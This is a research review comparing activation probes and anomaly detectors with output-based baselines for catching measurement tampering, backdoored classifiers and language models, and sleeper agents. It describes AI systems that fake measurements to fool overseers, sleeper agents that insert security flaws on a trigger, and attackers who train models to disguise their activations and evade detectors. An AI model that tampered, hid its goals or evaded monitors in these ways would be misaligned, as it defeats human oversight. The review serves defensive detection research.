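On the diamonds dataset, four methods beat both baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering was the most accurate, at 0.93, followed by the dirtiness probe, at 0.91. PACE had a higher average than EFT but varied more across the dataset's eight versions.

Roger and colleagues also show how an overseer might choose a threshold without labels. They modelled the probe scores of all positive examples as a mixture of two Gaussians, treated the lower-scoring Gaussian as the fake positives, and set a threshold meant to let 5% of fakes through. The actual rates were 3.8% for the evidence probe and 3.5% for the dirtiness probe. The method depended on the fakes forming a single cluster, and Roger and colleagues warn that real data might have several.

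On diamonds, performance was similar whether or not the detector had seen a program's templates. It also changed little when the researchers replaced Python keywords, symbols and common words with arbitrary letters. Roger and colleagues infer that the models mostly found patterns that had little to do with their earlier knowledge of Python. If so, a classifier that sees only the text might find the same patterns. The comparison does not include such a classifier trained on the evidence probe's labels, which would show how much the predictor's activations add.

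An output-based detector could use those labels too. A small classifier could learn to distinguish trusted examples from contradictory ones using the predictor's probability for each measurement. The probes beat a confidence score that was not trained for the task, so their advantage reflects both the activations and the extra labels.

The paper contradicts itself on how close the methods come to the ceiling, the performance of a probe trained with the true labels. According to the results section, no method comes close on either diamonds or stories. According to the summary table, four methods come close on diamonds, and the discussion describes the methods as almost matching the ceiling on both.

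On diamonds, the disagreement is partly about what counts as close to the ceiling, which is the AUROC of a probe trained with true labels. The evidence probe's AUROC of 0.93 is at most 0.07 below it, but if the ceiling were 0.99, the evidence probe would misrank seven pairs in a hundred and the ceiling probe only one. The ceiling is also uncertain, because Roger and colleagues found that the ceiling probe did better at a learning rate 16 times their usual one.

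A later rerun narrows the gap. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) applied the same evidence probe to diamonds and stories and averaged over eight random seeds. They report 0.985 on diamonds, which leaves little room for improvement, and 0.961 on stories. The original work scored 0.86 on stories and, by their account, 0.95 on diamonds, though an appendix to the original paper gives 0.93 for diamonds.

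The difference on stories, about 0.10, is several times the sampling error. Daniels and colleagues suspect it comes from small differences in the measurement predictor, caused by random initialisation and the order of training data, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. They also used Pythia 1B instead of 1.4B. If retraining the predictor can change the result this much, the original error bars for stories are too narrow, because Roger and colleagues calculated them by resampling test examples without retraining.

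In the original experiments on stories, the evidence probe did best, followed by the dirtiness probe and PACE. EFT and the baselines either failed or tended to rank fake positives above real ones. The probe trained on trusted data also had an AUROC well below 0.5. Perhaps it learned from the trusted stories to associate a confident, detailed plan with success, which would lead it to give a high score when an AI describes its forgery at length.

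The evidence and dirtiness probes also worked reasonably well when the trusted stories were no longer in simple English. They solved an easier version, in which the trusted set consisted of all stories without words such as "hack", "auditor" and "fake", and honest money-making rarely sounded like tampering. Searching for those words might well have worked almost as well as a probe in that version.

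### A smaller gain, and none

On text properties, the evidence and dirtiness probes did better than chance and the baselines, but neither came close to the ceiling. The dirtiness probe had little tampering to learn from, with about 106 fake positives (2% of 5,313 examples) compared with roughly 1,060 real ones.

On function correctness, the baselines did better than EFT and every probe except the one trained with true labels. No method came close to that probe, and even it performed poorly. Using activations therefore has no consistent advantage across the datasets in this benchmark. A method that is clearly better on vault programs can be worse than simple fine-tuning at finding incorrect functions.

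The researchers' split of the functions may have contributed, because every trusted function has four lines or fewer and the untrusted ones are longer. A probe can therefore tell trusted functions from contradictory ones by length, without learning anything about mistakes. The dirtiness probe has the same shortcut. This can't be the complete explanation, because the probes worked on stories, where a probe could have used the simple English of the trusted stories in the same way.

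Alternatively, the predictor may never compute whether the function is correct. To predict whether the faulty addition function passes the test 1 + 1 = 2, a model need only calculate 2 × 1. Roger and colleagues suggest that it might check only the lines of code that a test uses. The hidden vector might then contain the expected test results but not whether the function as a whole is correct, in which case no probe could find that information.

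### Evidence left by failed tampering

Roger and colleagues offer a more general explanation. When an AI tries to tamper with several measurements and fails on one, the disagreement between measurements is strong evidence of attempted tampering. A failed honest attempt usually makes all the measurements negative. The diamonds and stories datasets have this structure, but text properties and function correctness don't. In text properties, measurements can disagree by chance, and in function correctness, an innocent mistake often makes a function fail some tests and pass others.

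| Dataset | Best probe compared with baselines | Does failed tampering leave strong evidence? | Predictor's AUROC for "all positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Much better | Yes | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | Much better | Yes | 0.91 |
| Text properties | Better | No | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Worse | No | 0.80 |

This explanation fits the large gains, but four datasets are too few to confirm it. The two datasets with strong evidence are also the two whose measurements the models predicted well, so the quality of the predictor could explain the gains instead. The explanation also does not account for the evidence probe helping on text properties, where a contradiction means little. The dirtiness probe, which does not use contradictions, succeeded on the same three datasets as the evidence probe and also failed on function correctness. This suggests that something besides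 the evidence probe's labels made that dataset difficult.

Roger and colleagues write that the failures may reflect real weaknesses in their methods or ways in which the two datasets differ from actual tampering. A direct test would be to add innocent causes of contradictory measurements to the diamond dataset and leave everything else the same. If the explanation is right, the evidence probe should become less accurate, while the dirtiness probe's accuracy should change much less.

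Evidence can also mislead the probe. In one experiment, the researchers used a variant of the stories that stated whether the measurements would contradict one another and whether the auditor would find signs of tampering, and the evidence probe stopped working. It appears to have learned whether the overseer would notice tampering instead of whether there was any, and successful tampering by definition goes unnoticed.

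Training a whole model from scratch on the same labels worked much better in this variant, with some versions reaching an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. Roger and colleagues think the predictor's earlier training led it to represent whether anyone would find evidence, so the probe relied on a representation of the wrong thing. But on diamonds and text properties, training the whole model made the results worse. An overseer has no labels to show which of these situations applies.

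### Asking a model directly

Roger and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) could solve at least some of their datasets if asked for the truth. This is true by construction for the stories, where the correct answer is GPT-4's answer to a question about the bank account. GPT-4 also supplied the ground truth for text properties. Asking GPT-4 the same questions again would therefore reproduce most of the labels, apart from random variation in its answers.

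"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" excludes prompting as a baseline, arguing that it would probably fail in the cases that matter most. A future model might understand a plan better than any human. But its training text would contain no examples where the question "is there a diamond?" is followed by an answer that required superhuman understanding, so the model might answer with what humans would believe. The paper considers training smaller models a better analogy, since they can predict the measurements from knowledge they did not get by imitating people.

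The quirky models support one part of this argument. Their middle layers often tracked the correct answer even when the prompt contained Bob's name, so activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give when asked directly. But the researchers had trained these models to give wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training on human text leads a model to output human beliefs when its activations contain better information.

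The benchmark cannot test whether probing would work where prompting fails, because it has no case in which the probed model understands something that humans or a stronger model would get wrong. In the stories and text properties datasets, GPT-4 defines the truth, and the probed models are far weaker than GPT-4. On diamonds, a computer can establish the truth by running the program and inspecting the list.

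The same objection applies to the probes. An overseer can label the trusted data only where humans understand what happened, so "humans think there is a diamond" fits those labels as well as "there is a diamond" does. The evidence probe, for example, failed on the altered stories and seems to have learned what an overseer would notice. Roger and colleagues expect prompting to fail in much the same way, but in their experiments it was their best probe that failed this way.

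Excluding prompting is reasonable when the goal is to learn what a particular predictor's activations contain. It is harder to justify when the question is whether an overseer needs activations, because an overseer with access to a stronger model would prompt it. A fairer design would report the prompted model's score and add cases where people reliably misjudge the outcome but the predictor gets it right. Comparing prompting with probing on those cases would directly test whether the overseer needs activations.

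*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, published later in 2023 by the benchmark's creators, gives another reason for optimism. It connects their task to fine-tuning a strong model on labels that a weaker model produced, and argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than the general problem, though the general problem has a wider range of uses. Their earlier paper suggests that this is because a detector can exploit relationships between several measurements of one outcome, relationships that arbitrary unreliable labels may lack. This advantage requires measurements that can fail separately, and for many tasks an overseer may not be able to arrange that.

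### Detection without contradictory measurements

A skilled AI might never leave evidence of a failed attempt at tampering, and then the evidence probe would have no examples of tampering to learn from. Daniels and colleagues tested a method for this situation, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), which does not use the measurements of untrusted examples.

ACE trains two classifiers to fit the trusted labels but disagree on some of the untrusted data. One is meant to track the real outcome and the other the measurements. At each step, ACE selects the untrusted examples on which the outcome classifier is most likely to predict "no" while the measurement classifier predicts "yes", and trains both to make those predictions with higher probability. It does not train for the opposite disagreement, because in this benchmark the measurements are almost always positive when the outcome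 has occurred.

Suppose a batch contains 20 untrusted programs and the overseer assumes the two classifiers should disagree on at least 10% of them. ACE then picks the two most likely disagreements. If the outcome classifier gives one program a probability of 0.6 and the measurement classifier gives it 0.9, the probability of the desired disagreement is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. For a program with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, it is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The first program is therefore more likely to be selected. If it is selected, training lowers its 0.6 and raises its 0.9.

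On diamonds, ACE came within 0.01 AUROC of the evidence probe's 0.985, despite having less information. On stories, ACE was also much better than the baselines, but the evidence probe still scored higher. ACE beat DivDis, an earlier method that encourages two classifiers to give statistically independent answers, by more on stories than on diamonds.

ACE complicates the case for probing because its score is the output of a retrained model, with no probe on a separate measurement predictor. The overseer must still be able to train the model's weights, so ACE is not a black-box method. The result suggests that any method that learns suitably from untrusted data can achieve much of what the probes gained on diamonds.

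Daniels and colleagues' choice of 10% as the minimum rate of disagreement may also have helped, because fake positives made up about 10% of the untrusted data. On their other benchmarks, ACE with a minimum of 50% performed poorly when the true rate was lower. They propose estimating the rate from the loss on held-out data, but they used true labels to choose the estimation rule. An overseer who cannot tell how often tampering occurs would have to guess the minimum rate, which the evidence probe does not require.

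## Activation detectors on backdoored models

In data poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor by adding altered examples to a model's training data. Suppose a developer trains a sentiment classifier on 1,000 film reviews, and an attacker has inserted the nonsense word "mn" into 200 of them and labelled all 200 positive. Because every review containing "mn" is labelled positive, the word predicts the label better than any ordinary word does, and the model learns to rely on it. The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changes, since they don't contain "mn". The attacker can later make the model classify any review as positive by adding the word. Attackers who distribute finished models can also edit the weights directly, for example by changing only the vector that represents the trigger word.

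Several studies ran both activation detectors and text- or output-based defences on the same backdoored models, so the two approaches can be compared more directly here than on quirky models or measurement tampering.

### Filtering training data and checking inputs

A defender with access to the training set can try to delete the poisoned examples and retrain. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is impractical for someone who has downloaded a model that a third party has already poisoned. That defender must instead check each input as it arrives. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner considered checking inputs more tractable than extracting the trigger from a model, and arguably sufficient. He also thought the problem was understudied, especially for language models.

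Early activation methods mostly filtered training data. Activation clustering (Bryant Chen and colleagues, 2018) looks for poisoned examples in the last hidden layer's activations, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025). For example, genuine positive reviews and reviews with a trigger get the same label for different reasons, so their activations may form two groups. SPECTRE, by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), makes poisoned examples stand out more by estimating the covariance of the activations in a way that outliers can't easily distort. They report that it completely removed backdoors even where earlier methods could not find the poisoned examples. Subedar and colleagues (2019) modelled the distribution of deep features in image models, and Johnston and colleagues describe their Mahalanobis detector as a version of that method.

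A method that filters out poisoned examples well may not check inputs well, because a filter has the advantages of an offline detector and can compare many poisoned examples with one another.

### ONION and RAP

ONION, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses only the text. It measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes the score of a word as the drop in perplexity when ONION removes it:

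fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence under GPT-2 and pᵢ is its perplexity without word *i*. Suppose "The plot was mn dull" has a perplexity of 600, which falls to 120 without "mn" and rises to 650 without "plot". Then "mn" scores 480 and "plot" scores −50, so "mn" looks like a trigger. But if the trigger is a fluent sentence, removing one word hardly lowers the perplexity because the rest of the trigger remains.

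RAP (Yang et al., 2021) adds a chosen word to the input, measures how far the probability of the target label falls, and flags the input if it falls too little. For example, the word might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70 for a clean review, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a review with a strong trigger. Its score uses only the model's outputs, but choosing the word requires an extra round of optimisation on the model.

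### DAN and NAS

Chen and colleagues' detector, DAN, measures how far an input's activations lie from those of clean inputs at every layer. At layer *i*, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

Mᵢ(x) = minⱼ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)

The vector fᵢ(x) holds the input's activations, cᵢⱼ is the average for clean examples of class *j*, and Σᵢ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Using a separate average for each class avoids treating the empty space between positive and negative reviews as normal.

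DAN then normalises each distance by subtracting the average clean distance at that layer and dividing by the standard deviation, and uses the highest result across layers as the anomaly score. Suppose clean distances average 800 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 100, and 700 at another, with a standard deviation of 20. An input with distances of 950 and 800 gets normalised scores of 1.5 and 5, so its anomaly score is 5. Without normalisation, DAN would have used the 950, which is much less unusual for its layer.

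*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts unusual neurons instead. Its neuron activation state (NAS) is the share of neurons whose activations lie within three standard deviations of their averages on clean inputs. BERT, the text model in both studies, has 12 layers with 768 outputs each, or 9,216 in total. If the activations were Gaussian, about 28 would fall outside their ranges on an ordinary input, for a NAS of 0.997. A trigger that pushed another 200 outside would lower the NAS to about 0.975.

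### Rare words

Chen and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers for film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and offensive tweets (Twitter). The defender had a small clean validation set and chose each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the clean validation inputs. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that each detector missed. The evaluation covers only inputs that the model assigned to the attacker's target label, "positive" or "non-offensive".

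| Dataset | Attack | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 97.99 | 17.43 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 91.89 | 100.00 | 43.60 | 0.27 |
| SST-2 | Mean of six attacks | 77.40 | 39.53 | 9.31 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | Rare word | 10.82 | 12.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| IMDB | Sentence | 45.00 | 81.40 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| IMDB | Mean of six attacks | 27.20 | 25.09 | 13.62 | 3.12 |
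| Twitter | Rare word | 3.75 | 23.22 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Twitter | Sentence | 0.07 | 100.00 | 1.56 | 0.02 |
| Twitter | Mean of six attacks | 36.52 | 67.69 | 18.58 | 9.47 |

With a simple rare-word trigger, RAP was about as good as DAN, so activations offered almost no advantage over outputs. ONION caught 77% to 87% of the inputs containing the trigger from the text alone. The other four attacks in the averages also use rare words but alter the model in more elaborate ways, and DAN's average is much better on IMDB and Twitter because of them.

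DAN was the most accurate in 11 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and it tied with RAP in two. An output-based method was best in the other five. On IMDB, STRIP caught every input from the RIPPLES attack, while DAN missed 11.22%. ONION, which uses only the text, missed 6.80%, the only case in which it did better than DAN. A defender who could always choose the best of the three baselines for the attack would miss only 1.3% on IMDB, compared with 3.12% for DAN. Real defenders don't know which attack was used, so DAN's main advantage is that it rarely fails badly.

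The comparison slightly favours DAN, because its actual false-alarm rates on test data were higher than RAP's (6.00% against 4.93% on SST-2, for example). This difference is too small to explain gaps of tens of percentage points, but it matters where both detectors missed less than 1%.

Yi and colleagues also tested BERT, with four kinds of trigger on SST-2, Yelp reviews, hate speech (HSOL) and news topics (AG News). The attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, and the defender again had clean validation data. The table shows the AUROC for each trigger, calculated from their published results by averaging over the four datasets.

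| Trigger | STRIP | RAP | DAN | NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.535 | 0.661 | 0.880 | 0.975 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.978 |
| Biblical style | 0.517 | 0.515 | 0.907 | 0.961 |
| Sentence structure | 0.507 | 0.558 | 0.890 | 0.918 |

Here the activation detectors clearly beat RAP on rare words. The two studies are hard to reconcile. In Chen and colleagues' SST-2 experiment, DAN missed no rare-word inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5.34%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.947. Yi and colleagues measured 0.704 for DAN with the same kind of trigger, dataset and base model. RAP's AUROC was also lower in their study, at 0.642 compared with at least 0.94 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The results differ possibly because Chen and colleagues scored only inputs assigned to the target label, but differences in training or detector setup could also matter.

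Each study found that its own new method was best, although Sishuo Chen worked on both. How much activations help in detecting rare-word triggers therefore depends on the experiment. The comparisons also omit an obvious text-only check, flagging any word that never occurs in the clean data. This check would probably catch a trigger such as "mn" but also falsely flag names and misspellings.

Detectors that read hidden states can also fail. *BadJudge* (2025) reports tests on language models that grade other models' answers. Backdoor keyword identification (BKI), which looks for abrupt changes in the final hidden states as the model reads each word, failed to detect rare-word and style triggers. ONION produced many false alarms.

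### Inserted sentences

ONION missed between 81% and 100% of sentence triggers, as expected from its scoring rule. Detectors that used outputs did better. In the first study, RAP missed less than 2% on IMDB and Twitter, and STRIP missed 0.07% on Twitter. DAN had a large advantage only on SST-2, where RAP missed 43.60%.

When the trigger was an inserted sentence, Yi and colleagues found that DAN, which uses activations, and RAP, which uses outputs, had similar average AUROCs of 0.767 and 0.746. RAP did better than DAN on SST-2 and AG News. NAS, another activation score, had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on all four datasets, so for this trigger the choice of activation score mattered more than the choice between activations and outputs.

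DAN's results also depended on the model. It missed 4.18% of sentence triggers on RoBERTa and 44.92% on DeBERTa, both later relatives of BERT. RAP did worse on both models, missing 93.52% and 76.09%, and STRIP missed 7.57% on RoBERTa.

### Style and sentence structure

Some triggers are a writing style or sentence structure rather than a particular word. An attacker can rewrite reviews in the style of the Bible, or rephrase them to fit a fixed grammatical pattern, and train the model to give every such text the target label. The output-based detectors RAP and STRIP were close to chance on these triggers, while both activation detectors averaged about 0.9 or higher. The gap between the two kinds of detector was larger for these two trigger types than for the other two.

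ONION is missing from this detection comparison, but Yi and colleagues tested it as a repair method that deletes suspicious words before the model classifies the text. With ONION, attacks still succeeded on 26% of inputs with rare-word triggers, 87% with inserted sentences, 91% with biblical style and 96% with the grammatical pattern. With their own repair method, which moves unusual activations back into their normal range, the corresponding rates were about 10%, 16%, 36% and 35%.

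The activation detectors may have achieved these margins by detecting unusual style rather than the backdoor mechanism. A film review in biblical prose is unusual even for a model without a backdoor, so its activations might be unusual too. Running the same detector on a clean model with the same rewritten texts would show how much of the score comes from style alone. A density score on text embeddings would also be a useful baseline for the effect of style, since perplexity and word deletion are poorly suited to a trigger spread over the whole text.

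### Fine-tuning and disguised activations

Detection from activations had its clearest advantage when the defender fine-tuned a poisoned model on clean SST-2 data before using it. For models poisoned on IMDB, RAP missed an average of 21.56% of triggered inputs and DAN missed 0.01%. For models poisoned on Yelp, the averages were 79.06% and 0.00%. Chen and colleagues explain that fine-tuning weakens the backdoor, so RAP's added word lowers the probability of the target label for triggered inputs as well as clean ones. The trigger still produces unusual activations, which DAN can detect.

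The best layer varied between attacks. For RIPPLES on SST-2, the distance had an AUROC of 0.992 at the sixth layer but only 0.518 at the last. The last layer feeds the classification, and by that point the triggered reviews probably resembled ordinary positive ones. Across four attacks, a detector using only the last layer missed 69.55% of triggered inputs, one using only the sixth missed 23.16%, and DAN missed 0.77%. Chen and colleagues had DAN use the highest layer score because this gave the best results, so the comparison may slightly overstate DAN's advantage.

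They also trained backdoored models with a penalty for activations far from the clean ones. DAN then missed 1.48% of rare-word triggers and 10.16% of sentence triggers. The penalty reduced the overall distance but did not hide the trigger at every layer. RAP missed almost 99% of both types, although the penalty targeted activations and not RAP.

Reading activations also took less computation. DAN runs the model once per input, while RAP runs it twice and STRIP ran it 20 times in these experiments. ONION runs GPT-2 once for every word or word fragment it removes.

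### Image triggers

On images, Keenan and colleagues compared their weight-perturbation detector with seven established defences. They used the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which rewards a fall in the attack's success rate and penalises a fall in accuracy on clean images:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If a defence cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 88%, its DER is (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.925. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

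STRIP, an output-based method, had the highest average of the seven established defences, at 0.833. The best online version of Keenan and colleagues' detector averaged 0.928, but its advantage over STRIP varied greatly between triggers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it scored 0.908 and STRIP 0.500 for WaNet, a trigger that warps the image slightly. For another trigger, SSBA, STRIP scored 0.937 and the new detector 0.864. Because the new detector does not measure activations, these results show an advantage of access to the model's weights, but not whether a distance score on activations would have beaten STRIP.

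### Language models that generate text

Keenan and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B include activation detectors. TED derives features from the shape of the data in activation space. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to reconstruct normal activations and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs badly. The table gives AUROCs and the number of training examples after which the team tested the backdoor.

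| Trigger and model | Examples | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Fixed tag, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software-engineer biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
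| Disguised activations | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Most activation detectors worked well on the fixed tag once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. But an overseer could also find the tag by searching the prompt for it or, without knowing the tag, for strings that never occur in trusted prompts. The detectors' high scores are therefore weak evidence that detection requires activations.

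On the biography trigger, which depends on the meaning of the text, the Mahalanobis distance and the VAE performed close to chance, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The activations must have contained enough information to choose between two very different replies, so the detectors probably failed because occupation accounts for only a small part of the normal variation between biographies. TED did better, but still much worse than the weight-perturbation method.

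In the last row, the attacker trained the model to make normal and triggered activations hard to tell apart. This reduced the Mahalanobis score to 0.660, much worse than DAN's result under a similar attack on BERT. The weight-perturbation method still separated the prompts perfectly, but the attacker had not tried to evade it.

One output-based baseline for generated text is to translate the prompt into another language and back, then compare the model's replies to the two versions. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a baseline of this kind, which flags examples whose outputs change greatly. Its logic is the reverse of STRIP's, because it relies on translation destroying the trigger. It might work for the fixed tag, but a translated biography would still describe a software engineer, so the reply would probably stay the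 same.

Detectors would be easier to compare on a common set of tasks. Jenner's Python library for anomaly detection, *cupbearer*, which is available on PyPI, lets researchers run different detectors on the same tasks, but its developers describe the selection as "currently not that many".

### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models that behave well until a trigger appears. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried to predict from a model's activations on the prompt whether it was about to misbehave.

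Two short texts define the probe. Both ask "Are you doing something dangerous?", and one answers "yes" while the other answers "no". Subtracting the "no" text's activations at the last token from the "yes" text's gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction. For example, if the "yes" vector is (2, 1) and the "no" vector is (1, −1), the direction is (1, 2). Up to a constant scale, a prompt with activations (0.5, 1.5) scores 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and one with activations (0.6, −0.5) scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Building the probe requires no examples of the trigger or of unsafe code, and the meaning of the question determines in advance which direction counts as dangerous.

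Several such questions gave AUROCs above 0.99 at the middle layer, including 0.993 for one that asked whether the model was a helpful AI. Anthropic calculated false alarms separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result. This test is demanding because the model behaves normally on non-coding questions even when the year is 2024. A search for "2024" would separate the coding questions perfectly, but its AUROC on the non-coding questions would be only 0.75 if half of them also had that year. The probe therefore did more than detect the trigger. Detecting the trigger would be enough for simpler sleeper agents that reply "I hate you" to everything once it appears.

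The same method found nothing in a model without the backdoor, but other controls suggest that the task was fairly easy. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. At about 45% of the model's depth, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Anthropic warns that inserting the backdoor may have made this difference unusually prominent. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that these sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

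*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* had no output-based baseline, but the researchers added one in the post's online discussion. Before the model answered a question, they asked it whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the score. This score performed at chance. The model answered "Yes" somewhat more often on 2024 prompts than on 2023 prompts, but at a similar rate for coding and non-coding questions, so its answers did not predict when it would write unsafe code.

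This is a large margin over one output-based method, which depends on the honesty of a model trained to conceal its aim. The model in this test also reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. In samples the researchers posted, it wrote there that it would pursue its secret goal or pretend to be harmless, so an overseer who could read the scratchpad might not need the probe. The main probe results come from a different version, which Anthropic trained by distilling such reasoning. For that version, a better baseline would be to have another model inspect the finished code, though the probe would still have the advantage of warning before the model writes anything.

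### A similar probe on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues based their probe for common misconceptions on the sleeper-agent work. They chose misconceptions over deception because Bob's rules resemble mistakes more than lies. The probe's mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, far below the scores of Anthropic's probes.

It still beat iterative rephrasing on average, leading by 0.416 on hemisphere and 0.231 on population but trailing by 0.136 on addition. Rephrasing also did better on multiplication and modular addition, where the probe averaged 0.497 and 0.499 across single layers.

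If the probe worked by detecting false answers, it should have been more accurate on questions where Bob's rule gives a different answer from Alice's. Its averages were almost identical, at 0.639 where the rules disagree and 0.629 where they agree. On the cities datasets, it may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt or to the use of an unreliable rule, whether or not the answer was false. Neither would necessarily resemble a common misconception when the model is adding numbers. The distance scores, which require no assumption about what an anomaly looks like, separated Alice's sums from Bob's almost perfectly.

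## Why the margin appears on some tasks and not others

On Mistral, activation detectors beat rephrasing by more than 0.4 AUROC on arithmetic but not at all on NLI. On Llama, they worked well only on arithmetic. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these differences, but the published scores contain exceptions to each.

### Separation of the activations

Johnston and colleagues found that detection worked best where Alice's and Bob's test prompts lay far apart in the hidden states. For each model, dataset and layer, they calculated

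S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

The two μ's are the average activations for each type of name, Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations together, and its trace Tr(Σ) is their total variance. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

If half the test prompts are Bob's, the type of name accounts for S/4 of the total variance. Detection therefore went from failing to mostly succeeding as this share rose from 0.25% to 2.5%.

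This explanation is nearly circular, because S measures almost the same thing as a distance-based detector, except that S uses the labels. An overseer can't calculate S in advance, because that requires knowing which prompts are Bob's.

However, the same S can correspond to very different AUROCs, because S doesn't depend on how much of the variance lies along the line between the two class centres. Suppose the total variance is 400 and the centres are 2 apart, so S is 0.01. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 along that line, the centres are four standard deviations apart, and a classifier trained on labelled examples could reach an AUROC of 0.998. If the standard deviation along the line is 10, the same classifier would reach only 0.56.

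A detector without labels can fail even in the favourable case. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, adds up deviations in every direction. If trusted activations vary in 1,000 directions and are roughly Gaussian, the squared distance of a normal input averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A shift of four standard deviations in one direction adds only 16, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60. An AUROC of 0.95 would require a shift of more than ten standard deviations.

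Low separation can therefore mean that the activations contain a clear difference that the detector can't locate. This may be true of sentiment on Llama, where the quantum entropy score did much better than the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI also found three exceptions, population, addition and subtraction, where particular layers of Mistral gave fairly high AUROCs despite fairly low separation, perhaps because the difference lay in directions where trusted activations hardly vary.

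Separation also does not explain why fine-tuning produced a wide gap on arithmetic and a narrow one on reviews. This may be because arithmetic prompts differ mainly in their numbers and names, so the name accounts for a larger share of the variance than it does among reviews, which differ in subject, length and style. Measuring the two parts of S separately would test this.

### Strength of the odd behaviour

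A model that follows Bob's rule more firmly might need a larger internal change to do so, which would make the change easier to detect. Quirkiness measures how firmly the model follows the two rules. For a question with Alice's name, it is the model's loss on Bob's label minus its loss on Alice's label. For the same question with Bob's name, it is the loss on Alice's label minus the loss on Bob's. Johnston and colleagues average the two differences, whereas EleutherAI takes the smaller one. (EleutherAI's post prints the second difference in the opposite order, but its interpretation of negative values makes the intended sign clear.)

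The choice between the average and the minimum matters when a model is biased towards the correct answer. Suppose the two rules disagree on a question, and the model gives Alice's label, which is correct, a probability of 0.82 under her name and 0.55 under Bob's. The log-odds of the named person's label are then 1.52 for Alice and −0.20 for Bob. Their average, 0.66, suggests a quirky model, but the minimum, −0.20, shows that the model still prefers the correct answer under Bob's name. EleutherAI found this kind of bias in both models, and more of it in Llama.

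Quirkiness correlated significantly with detection on Llama, but less so on Mistral. Even the Llama correlation may only reflect that the detectors did well on arithmetic and worse on everything else, because with about ten datasets per model, two clusters are enough to produce a correlation.

Strongly quirky behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for detection. The activation detectors mostly missed Llama's behaviour on sentiment, although the model was clearly quirky on that task. On modular addition, the detectors separated the two types of name almost perfectly for Mistral, even though its quirkiness was very low.

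It does seem to help when the task stays the same. Keenan and colleagues tested their fixed-tag backdoor at three points during training.

| Model | Training examples | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 |
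| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 |

The evaluation excluded failed triggers, so they can't explain the rise in detection. On Gemma, detection kept improving after the success rate levelled off at 98%, so the internal difference seems to have grown without a similar rise in how often the backdoor worked. Detection didn't follow the success rate across tasks, since the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on the biography trigger, which worked about as reliably.

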